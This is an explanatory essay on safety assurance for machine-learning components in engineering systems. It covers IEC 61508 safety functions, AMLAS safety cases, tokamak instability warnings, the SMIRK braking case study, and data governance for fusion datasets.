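# Safety assurance for machine learning in scientific and engineering systems

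## Safety assurance and why learned components strain it

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that an engineered system is acceptably safe. Engineers practise it on safety-critical systems, those whose failure can injure people or destroy equipment, such as aircraft, railways, nuclear power stations and chemical plants. The resulting systems can be very safe. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

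These systems have begun to include learned components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. A learned component might recognise an obstacle in a camera image, forecast how a gas leak will spread, or adjust the magnets of a fusion experiment. The methods that made flying so safe were developed for parts whose makers could write down what each part should do. Nobody can do this in full for a learned component, and this causes most of the difficulty. Safety in this field means preventing physical harm, which is narrower than "AI safety" in public debate, where the term also covers fairness, privacy and economic effects.

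### Hazard, risk and the safety function

Much of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety functions that electrical and programmable devices carry out. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report on applying the standard's approach to AI, adopts its definitions. Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable.

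Under the last definition, nobody can call a system safe without first deciding how much risk people will accept, and that depends on the setting. The National Academies committee points out that the same aircraft has one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military use, and that the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than any passenger would today.

Engineers first try to design a hazard out. If they can't, they guard against it, and they rely on warning the user only as a last resort. A safety function is a form of guarding that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one specific hazardous event. Its specification covers what the function must do and how reliably it must do it. IEC 61508 defines four levels of reliability, called safety integrity levels, or SILs. In the overview by IEC (2022), a SIL 1 function cuts a risk by a factor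 of between 10 and 100, and each further level multiplies that range by ten, up to 100,000 at SIL 4. If an unprotected plant would kill someone about once in ten years, a SIL 1 function with a reduction factor of 80 would lengthen the interval to about 800 years, without making the accident any less severe.

### One interlock, from hazard analysis to acceptance

In its basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Someone has to lift the cover to clean the blade, so an interlock cuts power to the motor and applies a brake whenever the cover is lifted.

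Hazard analysis comes first. It might show that the cover must not rise more than 5 mm without the brake engaging, and that the blade must stop within one second. Risk assessment then estimates how bad a failure would be, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and how often anyone lifts the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. Together they produce a single requirement: when the cover lifts by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and the brake stops the blade within one second, at SIL 2.

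The next stage is design, which *The SISTEMA Cookbook 6* (Apfeld, Hauke and Otto, 2015) describes for a similar case, the safety door of a lathe. The designer splits the function into steps and assigns hardware to each. For the lathe door, a position switch detects the event, a safety relay unit interprets the signal, and a motor drive with a built-in stop function switches the dangerous part off. The designer then estimates the probability of a dangerous failure per hour for the whole chain, and revises the design until the estimate meets the required level. For the blade, the chain runs from the interlock switch through the circuit and contactors to the motor and brake.

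Verification checks the built interlock against the requirement, for example by raising the cover 5 mm and timing how long the blade takes to stop. Validation checks whether the requirement was the right one. If cleaners can slip a finger under the cover when it is raised only 4 mm, the interlock passes verification but fails validation. In sectors that require it, certification is the formal decision by an authority or accredited body that the product meets the applicable requirements. These conclusions hold only within the operational domain, the range of conditions in which the device is meant to work. In many industries, the developer gathers the evidence into a structured argument called a safety case.

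Even with parts this simple, failures tend to originate in the written requirement. IEC cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which traced the primary cause to the specification in 44 percent of cases and to design and implementation in 15 percent. Apfeld and colleagues complain that after almost two decades of practice they still find incomplete or misleading definitions of safety functions, some in the standards themselves.

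### What changes when the component is learned

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the switch with a camera and a neural network that recognises a hand near the blade. The old requirement contained the figure 5 mm, but no comparable sentence defines a hand in terms of pixels. Instead, the developers collect pictures with and without hands, label them, and train the network until its answers match the labels. As the National Academies committee puts it, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples."

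Such a specification is always incomplete, since no one can photograph every glove in every light. Relying on the network between its examples assumes smoothness, meaning that an input between two known cases should get an answer between theirs. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, proposes checking this by drawing a straight line between the network's outputs for two neighbouring training examples and computing the furthest the network strays from that line. A small distance means the network behaves well between the points, but Dietterich concedes that the available methods for computing it may not scale. The network can also learn to rely on irrelevant features of its examples. The National Academies committee describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

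Learned components also make a different kind of error. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network to minimise its average error over the examples. That average rarely reaches zero, and even if it did, the network could still give wrong answers on new inputs. Minimising the average also favours accuracy on common cases over rare ones, and accidents tend to come from the rare ones. Safety engineers sort failures into random hardware failures, such as a contact wearing out, and systematic failures, which someone built in by mistake. A trained network's errors fit neither category well. The same picture produces the same wrong answer every time, so a second copy of the network gives no protection. But the developers have no faulty line of code to correct, and they can describe the fault only by how often it shows up.

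Dietterich stresses that learning theory offers statistical guarantees only for inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training set. If real operation concentrates on a region that the data covered poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large. Distribution shift is any mismatch between the training data and the data encountered in use. The National Academies committee traces it to gaps in the data, to training on simulations that differ from reality, and to changes in how often each kind of case appears, as when a hospital adopts a model trained by a university hospital whose patients are very different.

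One remedy is to add a second component that raises an alarm when an input looks unfamiliar. But engineers can test this detector only on the kinds of unfamiliar input they have already thought of. For the blade, they might not have thought of a cleaner with a prosthetic hand. The estimate of the detector's accuracy holds only if the test inputs resemble the unfamiliar inputs still to come, and the committee notes that no one can check this before the system goes into service.

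The committee's most important finding is that a division between two professions underlies the technical problems. Safety engineers start from the operational domain and its hazards and work towards a design, while machine-learning researchers often start from existing data, much of it collected for another purpose, and report a benchmark score. The committee found minimal interaction between the two groups and wants a new engineering discipline that draws on both, which would affect how universities teach.

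### Ninety-seven percent and one in a billion

The National Academies committee illustrates the gap between machine learning and safety-critical engineering by comparing their error rates. The best image classifier it cites is right on 97.0 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which means an error rate of 3 percent. The common baseline for a safety-critical system with an algorithmic component is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The 97.0 percent figure dates from a 2019 paper, and another chapter of the same report uses 95 percent, but a few percentage points either way would still leave a gap of roughly seven orders of magnitude.

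The two numbers measure different things. The first is a share of pictures in a fixed collection, and it gives every mistake equal weight, including the many that could never hurt anyone. The committee gives no unit for the second, but safety engineers usually state such targets as dangerous failures, or deaths, per hour of operation. Apfeld and colleagues calculate such rates for machine controls, and Dietterich gives one death in 10⁸ hours as the acceptable risk for a heavy truck on a freeway.

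A classifier's error rate per image cannot be converted into a vehicle's rate of dangerous failures per hour without further facts. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and a classifier that errs on 3 percent of them would mislabel 1,080. If the errors are scattered single frames, the vehicle may never react to any of them, but misclassifying a pedestrian for three seconds can cause a fatal collision. The danger depends on where the errors fall, how long they last and what the rest of the vehicle does in the meantime, none of which is determined by the classifier alone.

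This seems a better reason for the committee's conclusion than the size of the gap. The committee itself reasons that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap by themselves, so engineers have to design a system that meets the target even though its learned components do not. They can add radar and lidar, which may still work when the camera fails, or mechanisms that detect faults. They can also have the component report its uncertainty for each input, and have the system act on the component's answer only when that uncertainty is low.

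Redundancy helps most when sensors fail independently. If six sensors each missed 3 percent of obstacles independently, all six would miss the same obstacle less than once in a billion times. Real sensors share causes of failure, such as fog, and the hard part of the safety argument is showing how much they do. The committee also wants learned components redesigned to maintain a verified level of accuracy across their whole operational domain.

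### The tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. Its purpose is to release energy by fusing light nuclei. The largest will be ITER, an international project in southern France. Its plasma will occupy 840 cubic metres and reach 150 million °C, according to ITER's *The TOKAMAK*. Eighteen D-shaped magnets around the vessel provide the main confining field, and ITER's *THE MACHINE* gives their total magnetic energy as 41 gigajoules. A strong electric current through the vessel turns the gas into plasma and begins to heat it, and auxiliary heating then brings it to the required temperature. Throughout, the plasma control system, a set of real-time computers, reads the sensors and commands the magnets, heating and gas.

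In a disruption, confinement fails suddenly and the plasma rapidly releases its stored thermal and magnetic energy. The resulting strong electric field can accelerate electrons to nearly the speed of light, in beams that carry millions of amperes. According to *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (2026), ITER's disruption mitigation system must spread the heat that reaches the wall, protect the vessel from the electron beams, and limit the electromagnetic forces on the structure. An orderly shutdown of ITER's full current of 15 million amperes takes at least 60 seconds even in ideal conditions, but the reliability of disruption forecasts can drop steeply beyond a few milliseconds ahead. No human operator can act on a warning that short, which is part of the appeal of fast learned models.

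A disruption mainly threatens the machine, and fusion engineers keep machine protection separate from the protection of people. ITER has separate tiers for ordinary control, for protecting the investment, and for protecting people and the environment from nuclear and other hazards. *Advancing the ITER interlock system* (Brans, 2020) describes the middle tier, in which programmable controllers handle slower events and faster circuits handle plasma events, for example by triggering the disruption mitigation system. Alvaro Marqueta, the engineer responsible for the interlocks, told Brans that if a controller fails, it will go into a known, safe state. It would be hard to promise that a neural network would do the same.

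The methods of IEC 61508 for protecting people can also be used to protect equipment, as IEC explicitly allows, but the consequences of failure differ. A missed disruption may lead to repairs and lost operating time. It should not expose anyone to radiation, provided the separate safety system is independent, which the designers have to demonstrate.

### Four roles for a learned component

A model might judge a plasma to be slightly further from instability than it is. How much an error like this matters depends on what the component is for.

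As an offline design aid, the model helps engineers choose a magnet layout or plan an experiment. Its errors can cause damage only if simulations, reviews and cautious first trials all miss them. The main danger is that these checks rely on the same model, or on the data that caused the errors.

A model used as a real-time estimator supplies a forecast, or a quantity that the sensors do not measure directly, and an operator or a conventional controller acts on it. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes such an estimator for ships that take on hydrogen fuel. The estimator infers the size of a leak from early sensor readings and forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds, so that operators can act before an emergency shutdown becomes necessary. On test data, its mean error in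 hydrogen concentration was about 0.018, compared with a sensor precision of ±0.01. No open dataset exists for the ship compartment where it would operate, so the data came from experiments in an open-ended rectangular channel, and its accuracy in the compartment is unknown.

That would be alarming in a shutdown system, but Flehmig and colleagues kept the model out of theirs. A conventional controller closes the valves when the gas reaches its flammability limit, regardless of the forecast. They claim level D in the ISO/IEC scheme, which grades uses of AI from A1 (automated decisions inside a safety system) to D (no influence on the safety function). The claim is convincing for the valves but less so for the operators, who might put off a manual shutdown because the forecast looks reassuring. IEC counts a decision-support tool as a safety-related system if its wrong results affect safety,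 so a developer who says that a model only advises still has to show what people do with the advice.

A controller acts on the machine, so its errors affect its later inputs. If it pushes the plasma a little too close to the limit, the next sensor readings come from a state that may be rarer in the training data, where its next command is less trustworthy. Average accuracy on recorded data is therefore weak evidence that the loop will stay stable. The National Academies committee warns that controllers trained by trial and error can be highly effective and still become unstable. Engineers usually put conventional limits and a protection system around the learned controller, so it has to perform well but is not the last defence.

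A protection function is the last defence, and an error there does the most damage. If the model wrongly predicts a safe margin, the mitigation system stays idle and the disruption hits the wall. A more cautious model raises more false alarms, each of which ends an experiment and fires a system meant for emergencies. The designers have to choose an alarm threshold that trades missed disruptions against false alarms, and to justify it they need to know both rates under the conditions in which the machine will run.

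## Building a safety case for a learned component

Choosing an alarm threshold for a protection function requires test results and an explanation of why the tests resemble real operation, why the tolerated rate of missed warnings is low enough, and what the rest of the machine does when the model is wrong. A safety case sets out this reasoning so that other people can check it. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) lists five industries whose standards or regulations require one: automotive, rail signalling, nuclear power, defence, and oil and gas.

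### Claims, evidence and context

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the interlock stops the blade within one second". Evidence is whatever supports the claim, such as timing records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, usually by splitting a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can settle each. Context specifies the machine, software version and operating conditions that the claim covers. For example, timing records from a new brake support a claim about new brakes but not worn ones.

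Engineers often draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a claim, which GSN calls a goal. A parallelogram holds the strategy for splitting a claim into smaller ones, and a circle holds the supporting evidence. Rounded boxes hold context, and ovals marked A or J hold assumptions or justifications. A small diamond marks a branch that still needs work. The diagram helps a reviewer pick out a claim and check what supports it, though the argument can still be bad. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom had used a structured notation. Four had complaints, including that the extra symbols distract from premises and reasoning.

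People who write safety cases often reuse arguments from earlier ones. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that this can be dangerous if the argument is used inappropriately. As a safeguard, they recommend patterns, which are GSN diagrams that keep the general structure of an argument and leave blanks for the details of each system.

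### The six stages of AMLAS

Their own patterns are part of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed by researchers at the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published the original version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), and the 2025 journal article revises it, mostly in the last stage. The method is mainly for models trained on labelled examples before the system goes into use. Safety work runs alongside development, and a failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

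| Stage | What goes in | What the team produces | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies its share of the system's safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements; system and environment descriptions | Performance and robustness requirements for the model; validation results | The model's requirements preserve the intent of the component's |
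| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements with a justification; separate sets for development, internal testing and verification; a log of how the team made them; validation results | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | The chosen model; a development log; internal test results | The development approach is sound, and the model meets its requirements on the internal test data |
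| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and the verification data | Verification results; a log of methods and of independence from the developers | The model meets each requirement on inputs absent from development |
| 6. Deployment | The model; system and environment descriptions; system safety requirements and operating scenarios (2021) or a platform specification (2025) | Integration test results; a log of expected errors (2021) or of deployment assumptions (2025) | The component still satisfies its safety requirements inside the working system |

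At the end of each stage, the team fills in that stage's pattern with its own documents, and the six completed arguments together form the component's safety case. The stage 1 diagram contains a large assumption, that the system's safety engineers identified the right requirements. AMLAS leaves the defence of that assumption to the safety case for the whole system.

### An argument for an instability warning

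Suppose a tokamak has a steerable microwave beam, which normally heats the core of the plasma. Some instabilities start as a small magnetic disturbance and grow until they cause a disruption. If a neural network warns of such an instability early enough, the control system can redirect the beam to the disturbance and shrink it. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

Scoping starts from the hazard, an instability that grows unchecked into a disruption that damages the vessel. The network contributes by missing an instability or warning too late. False warnings matter too, since each one takes heat from the core and may spoil the experiment.

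The machine runs 500 pulses a year, and an instability develops in 100 of them. Its owners will accept up to ten disruptions a year from this cause. Redirecting the beam in time works in 95 percent of cases, so five of the 100 would end in a disruption even with a perfect network. If the network misses a fraction *m* of instabilities, and every missed one disrupts, the yearly total is 100*m* + 5(1 − *m*). This is at most ten if *m* is no more than about 5.3 percent. The team therefore requires the network to warn of at least 95 percent of instabilities.

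The warning has to come at least 200 milliseconds before the point of no return, after which the disturbance is too large for the beam to control. That leaves time for computing and signalling, which take up to 30 milliseconds, for the mirror that steers the beam to move, which takes 100, and for the heating to work, which takes another 70. False warnings may occur in at most 5 percent of quiet pulses, because the owners will tolerate 20 spoiled pulses among the 400 quiet ones. The same requirements would apply if a physicist watching a screen gave the warnings instead of a neural network.

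In the requirements stage, the team translates these figures into properties of the network's output. It is easy to choose the wrong measure, such as the percentage of risk scores that are correct. The network produces a score every 10 milliseconds, or 1,000 in a ten-second pulse. Suppose the signs of an instability appear 400 milliseconds before the point of no return. The score should be high throughout that interval, which covers 40 scores in each unstable pulse, or 4,000 out of 500,000 over the year. A network that never gave a warning would therefore be correct on 99.2 percent of scores.

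Paterson and colleagues face a similar problem in their example, a network that detects stop signs. They allow it to report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 percent of camera frames, which makes sense only if a later component combines several frames before the car brakes. The plasma team also combines several results, defining a warning as three consecutive scores above a threshold and counting the 200 milliseconds from the third. It sets its performance requirements per pulse, with timely warnings in 95 percent of unstable pulses and false warnings in no more than 5 percent of quiet pulses.

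Robustness requirements cover inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. The same two percentages must hold with any one magnetic sensor missing, with twice the usual noise, and across a stated range of plasma current and heating power. To validate the full set of requirements, the team can simulate a year of operation with a hypothetical network that barely meets each one and check whether fewer than ten disruptions occur.

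For the data stage, the team has to show that its recorded pulses are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for these requirements. In model learning, several candidate networks will probably pass the internal tests. One might miss 2 percent of instabilities and give false warnings in 4 percent of quiet pulses, while another misses 4 percent and gives false warnings in 1 percent. Choosing between them means weighing the risk of a damaged wall against the risk of a spoiled experiment, so the machine's owners should take part. The team records the reasons for the choice in the development log.

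A separate team then verifies the chosen network on pulses that the developers have never seen. Hawkins and colleagues want this team to test the model "to breaking point", which means collecting realistic but difficult cases, such as an instability that begins while a sensor is dead and the plasma current is still rising. To check the performance requirements, the team counts timely, missed and false warnings. To check robustness, it repeats the count with each sensor removed in turn, with added noise, and at the edges of the stated range. Mathematical proof may also show that the network is robust to some small changes in its inputs. Because a test set full of difficult cases doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary operation, the team also needs a sample of ordinary pulses and should report the two sets of results separately.

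Deployment can invalidate earlier test results. In the stop-sign example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the network's numbers at lower precision, so the developers have to repeat their tests on that computer. The plasma team would replay recorded pulses through the real control computer and check the 30-millisecond limit. It could then run the network in shadow mode, in which the network issues warnings during live experiments but cannot control the beam. Once the network is in service, monitors check that its inputs stay within the assumed range. If the inputs leave that range, the control system ignores the network and uses a conventional rule instead. If the heating system were upgraded, the team would have to revisit the original requirements, because the 200 milliseconds might no longer be right.

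Recorded pulses would not be enough for a network that steered the beam itself, because its actions would change its later inputs. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to networks that learn by trial and error. In the adapted method, the third stage produces plans for training, testing and verification instead of fixed data sets, and requirements apply to whole sequences of actions. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. One requirement states that the vehicle "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of ...". This presumably means that at most one mission in ten may end in a collision, but such loose wording is a poor basis for the tests that depend on it.

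### Published applications

The most informative application from outside York is *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, in a driving simulator and published the complete safety case for its network, with 34 items of evidence. One requirement allowed false detections in at most 0.1 percent of images within 80 metres. The network alone failed this requirement, with a rate of 0.21 percent on the verification images. The team then added a second network that rejects detections unlike the training data, and the rate fell to 0.015 percent. However, missed pedestrians within 50 metres rose from 0.18 to 3.2 percent of images, still below the limit of 7 percent.

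Borg and colleagues also ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian in the car's path, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. The system recognised the pedestrian at the first opportunity in all 25, but the car hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and barely slowed before impact. Both collisions met the written criterion for passing, which was that the car begins to brake, as it did in every scenario. The scoping stage matters so much because a network can meet all its requirements while the system containing it still hits people.

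Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) define the scope more carefully in *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*. Their satellites must locate a fire to within 200 metres, find 95 percent of the fires in their images, and raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. The emergency services must also hear of a fire within three hours of its start. The team did not assign this requirement to the network, because it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes overhead and how fast it can send data. On the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* web page, a manager at the satellite company involved describes the mission as simulated.

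Two medical uses of AMLAS come closer to real operation. Paterson and colleagues report that a team applying it to a model that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis struggled most with the first two stages, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. Another team applied AMLAS to a diagnostic aid for prostate cancer, now in clinical trials and clinical use. After deployment, the team found a hazard that its original analysis had missed, in which the system correctly detects a cancer but marks too little of the affected tissue. The team reopened its hazard analysis, as the method requires. This supports monitoring after deployment, but it also shows that the original safety case was incomplete.

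Paterson and colleagues claim only "some evidence of applicability". None of these applications included a comparison between a system built with AMLAS and a similar one built without it, so they can't show that the method makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues also say that how to define precise metrics for a model's safety requirements is an open question.

### Confirmation bias and shared flaws

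People who write a safety case usually want the system to go into service. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 12 gave compliance with a standard, regulation or contract as a reason for preparing a safety case. Authors with this goal can easily collect evidence for the expected conclusion without looking for evidence against it. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, as an example of this confirmation bias. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died, although the fleet had a completed safety case. An independent review later found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years.

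Something milder may have happened with SMIRK. Borg and colleagues expected trouble with children, who occupy few pixels, so they checked that group separately and found that the system missed only 0.81 percent of them within 50 metres. But their published results show that most of the pedestrians the second network rejected were men. Misses rose from 54 to 2,600 among adult male figures, and only from 74 to 87 among adult women. The totals imply that all the added misses were within 50 metres. If men appear at that range about as often as children do, the system missed roughly 8 percent of the men there, above the 7 percent limit it met for pedestrians overall.

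Pieces of evidence can also share a flaw. In the plasma example, a single program might label all the data by marking the point of no return from one magnetic signal. If it marks that point 50 milliseconds late, a warning that seems to come 200 milliseconds ahead really comes 150 ahead, and the beam arrives too late. The internal tests and the independent verification would both miss this error because they use the same labels, so the verification adds little to the internal tests. Keeping the verification data secret from the developers doesn't help.

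SMIRK has the same weakness, since its training images, test images and driving scenarios all came from one simulator. Every simulated pedestrian also had the same radar signature, and Borg and colleagues concede that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results. The remedy is evidence from a different source. For example, the plasma team could ask physicists to relabel a sample of pulses by hand, using a different instrument.

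### Putting a number on confidence

Several methods estimate how likely a safety case's main claim is to be true. An analyst can treat the argument as a Bayesian network, assign a probability to each piece of evidence and a strength to each link, and calculate the probability of the main claim. Dempster–Shafer theory is an alternative that separates disbelief from ignorance. One recent version needs four numbers for each piece of evidence and three more for each claim above it, so an industrial case with about 500 elements would need at least 1,500 judgements.

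Thirteen of the 19 practitioners had a negative opinion of such methods, one had a positive opinion, and only two had used them on a real system. Diemert and colleagues ask what anyone should do with a result of 0.82, or whether more work that raised it to 0.87 would justify deployment. Some participants thought that a baseless number was worse than none, because engineers are used to trusting numbers. Diemert and colleagues also report that Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the worked examples in several publications and either had little success or got implausible results. *Defeater Cards* (2026) adds that people can manipulate confidence measures to give an illusion of rigour.

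A simpler proposal is to count how many doubts a case has resolved, such as seven out of nine. The count isn't a probability, and authors can inflate it by rewording ordinary claims as doubts they have already answered. For the plasma network, it seems better to report the measured miss rate with its statistical uncertainty and describe each remaining doubt about the labels and the data.

### Recorded doubts and independent review

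Safety cases are criticised for confirmation bias, and the main response is to have their authors argue against them using defeaters. A defeater is an explicit reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. It goes into the diagram next to the claim, and the team must answer it, fix the problem, or openly accept the remaining risk. Twelve of the 19 practitioners had used defeaters. One worked for an organisation that already produced a safety case for each product release. The first time its engineers searched for doubts systematically, they found about 25 problems they had never noticed, and around a dozen had no easy fix. This is encouraging, but it is one person's recollection, and nobody checked whether a second ordinary review would have found the same problems or how many of them could have hurt anyone.

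It is also hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the lack of a structured way to find them, and sorts published examples into types as a start. *CoDefeater* explores whether language models can suggest more. Some practitioners think that answering a defeater only restores the earlier level of confidence in the argument, while others think that surviving a serious challenge should raise it. The second view seems right only when the challenge had a real chance of succeeding.

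*Defeater Cards* recommends recording the rationale, assumptions and severity of each doubt, above all when the team dismisses it. For the plasma network, the team might record that the labels may place the point of no return too late, assuming that the magnetic signal lags behind the disturbance, and that most warnings would be useless if this were true. The team could resolve the doubt by citing the hand-labelled sample. If someone later replaced the magnetic sensors, the record would show that the old answer no longer applied.

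All 19 practitioners relied on review by colleagues or independent assessors, although one thought people put too much faith in it. Five described a stricter form in which the reviewer checks whether the premises of each step in the argument support its conclusion. Publishing a safety case lets outsiders review it too. They can see SMIRK's high miss rate for men only because Borg and colleagues released their results for each group, and they could not have seen it if a company had kept the safety case confidential.

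Seventeen of the 19 participants said that assessing confidence in a safety case had helped their projects, though Diemert and colleagues recruited all 19 through their own professional contacts. Fourteen had used the results to communicate with managers, customers and other stakeholders, but only six had used them to support a decision to deploy the system.

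## Data governance as safety evidence

In the plasma example, a program marked the point of no return 50 milliseconds late, which made useless warnings look timely. A reviewer could have found the same mistake in a written requirement by reading the number. But a network's specification is its training examples, and nobody can find a late label by reading the network. The reviewer has to check records of which sensor and clock produced the data, which program labelled it, and which pulses someone left out. Those records belong in the safety case alongside the test results.

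Provenance is the history of a piece of data, from its origin through every later change. Data governance is the wider set of rules and responsibilities for collecting, documenting, changing and sharing data. Fusion laboratories have decades of recordings made for physics research, so much of their work is finding out what those recordings can be used for.

### One reading, from sensor to training set

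A pickup coil is a small loop of wire near the wall of a tokamak that produces a voltage when the magnetic field changes. Electronics turn the voltage into integers, and software converts these into a field strength using a calibration factor. Suppose technicians replace the coil with one that reads 10 percent low, but nobody updates the factor. A growing disturbance then looks smaller than it is, and the network warns late.

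*The Data Fusion Labeler (dFL)* (Michoski, Waller and colleagues, 2025) lists undocumented calibration changes, drifting units, skewed time stamps and reversed polarity among the faults that can overwhelm the physical signal in fusion data. For example, some instabilities raise the magnetic field on one side of the ring and lower it on the other. If someone connects one of two opposite coils backwards, reversing its polarity, both will show a rise, and the network may misclassify the instability as a harmless change in the whole plasma.

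Time stamps matter because the network's main requirement concerns warning time. If the coil's stamps are 30 milliseconds too early compared with those that mark the point of no return, every test will overstate the network's warning time by 30 milliseconds. Consistent errors in units matter less, since developers usually rescale each signal before training, which removes them. But a mismatch between the archive and the live feed is dangerous, such as when the archive stores plasma current in kiloamperes and the control computer sends amperes.

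The reading then needs a label. *FusionMAE* (2025), which describes a network for the Chinese tokamak HL-3, labels data by the time remaining before a disruption and leaves an ambiguous band out of training. This avoids training the network on arbitrary labels, but it also leaves the network with no examples from the period when the decision is hardest. Labelling by hand is slow, and Michoski and colleagues report that their software lets a team label more than 200 shots (plasma pulses) an hour instead of a handful a day. The lead author works for the company that develops the tool. Even if the figure is right, labelling faster with a faulty rule would also produce errors faster.

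Next, someone decides what to exclude. *TokaMark* (Rousseau, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) prepared 11,573 shots from MAST, a British tokamak that ran from 1999 to 2013, as a public test for machine-learning models. It kept estimates of the plasma's shape only where the calculation had converged. This is sensible, but for most shape variables 38 percent of the values are missing, mainly at the beginnings and ends of shots. Shots can end in a disruption, so a filter for bad data can also remove the lead-up to an accident.

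How developers fill in missing values also matters. The baseline networks in *TokaMark* rescale each signal so that its average is zero, then replace missing values with zero. A dead sensor therefore gives the network the same input as a sensor with an average reading. Rousseau and colleagues offer these networks only as a starting point, and a protection function would need a separate flag for missing data.

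No sensor measures the plasma's shape directly, so laboratories calculate it from magnetic readings with programs such as EFIT. Michoski and colleagues warn that small differences in the program's version, the set of coils or the filtering can lead to different conclusions about stability. If the data set doesn't include the version, a later team can't tell whether the control room is running the same calculation that produced the network's training data.

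Access rights determine who can change the data and who can check them. If anyone can overwrite a file under its old name, the team may retrain the network on pulses other than those in its safety case. If the verifiers can't see the raw readings, they have to trust the developers' processed ones. The data also need an owner, a named person who is told about the replaced coil and decides whether the network can stay in service. Without an owner, the technicians might log the replacement correctly while the network keeps running on the old calibration.

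### From the operational domain to data requirements

In its data stage, AMLAS asks for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For the plasma network, the operational domain gives these words definite meanings.

Relevant pulses come from the machine as it is now, with the same coils, wall and heating. The team has to justify using any older ones. Completeness means covering the stated range of plasma current and heating power. Dividing each into three bands gives nine combinations. Balance requires enough unstable pulses in every combination to learn from and test on, even though quiet ones will always outnumber them. The machine produces about 100 unstable pulses a year, which would be 11 per combination if they were spread evenly, but they will be spread unevenly. Reserving a fifth of them for verification provides an average of about two test pulses per combination each year.

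The 200 milliseconds of warning contain no slack, so any error in the labels reduces the time available for heating. The team might therefore require labels accurate to within 10 milliseconds and raise the required warning to 210 milliseconds.

It then compares the requirements with the data it has. The table below shows how this comparison would look if the team wanted to train its network on the MAST archive. The missing-value figures come from Rousseau and colleagues, and the campaign figures come from *Real-time Tokamak Equilibrium Reconstruction Under Limited Experimental Data via Physics-Grounded Synthetic Pre-training* (2026), which used 7,286 MAST shots.

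| Part of the domain | Coverage | Consequence for a warning network |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns M6 and M7 | 5,054 shots, 77% of time slices | Results mostly describe the machine during two campaigns |
| Campaign M8 | 559 shots, 3% of time slices | Weak evidence about this period |
| Plasma current | No values missing | Usable throughout |
| Flux loops (magnetic sensors) | 3.5% missing | Usable with a rule for gaps |
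| Saddle coils (magnetic sensors) | 23% missing | The network has to work without them |
| Calculated plasma shape | 38% missing for most quantities, mainly at the starts and ends of shots | Weak where disruptions occur |
| Electron temperature and density | 46% missing | Unsuitable as a required input |

The 2026 study used M8 as its whole validation set, but each M8 shot supplies about 11 usable time slices, compared with 32 or 33 in M6 and M7. Counting shots alone would hide this shortfall.

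The team would still need labelled shots to add the most important row, the number of instabilities of each kind. Rousseau and colleagues designed their 14 tasks to need few expert labels. They also score models by average error across shots, so good predictions on many quiet shots can offset a bad prediction before a disruption. The National Academies committee wants public data sets that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each.

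### Why dangerous states are scarce

Disruptions occurred in roughly 3 to 4 percent of routine shots at JET, a large European tokamak, according to a survey cited in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026). At that rate, an archive of 10,000 shots contains 300 to 400 disruptions from all causes combined. Good operation makes disruptions even rarer, because operators learn to stay away from the limits. And when an alarm triggers the mitigation system, the data can't show whether the plasma would have disrupted without it.

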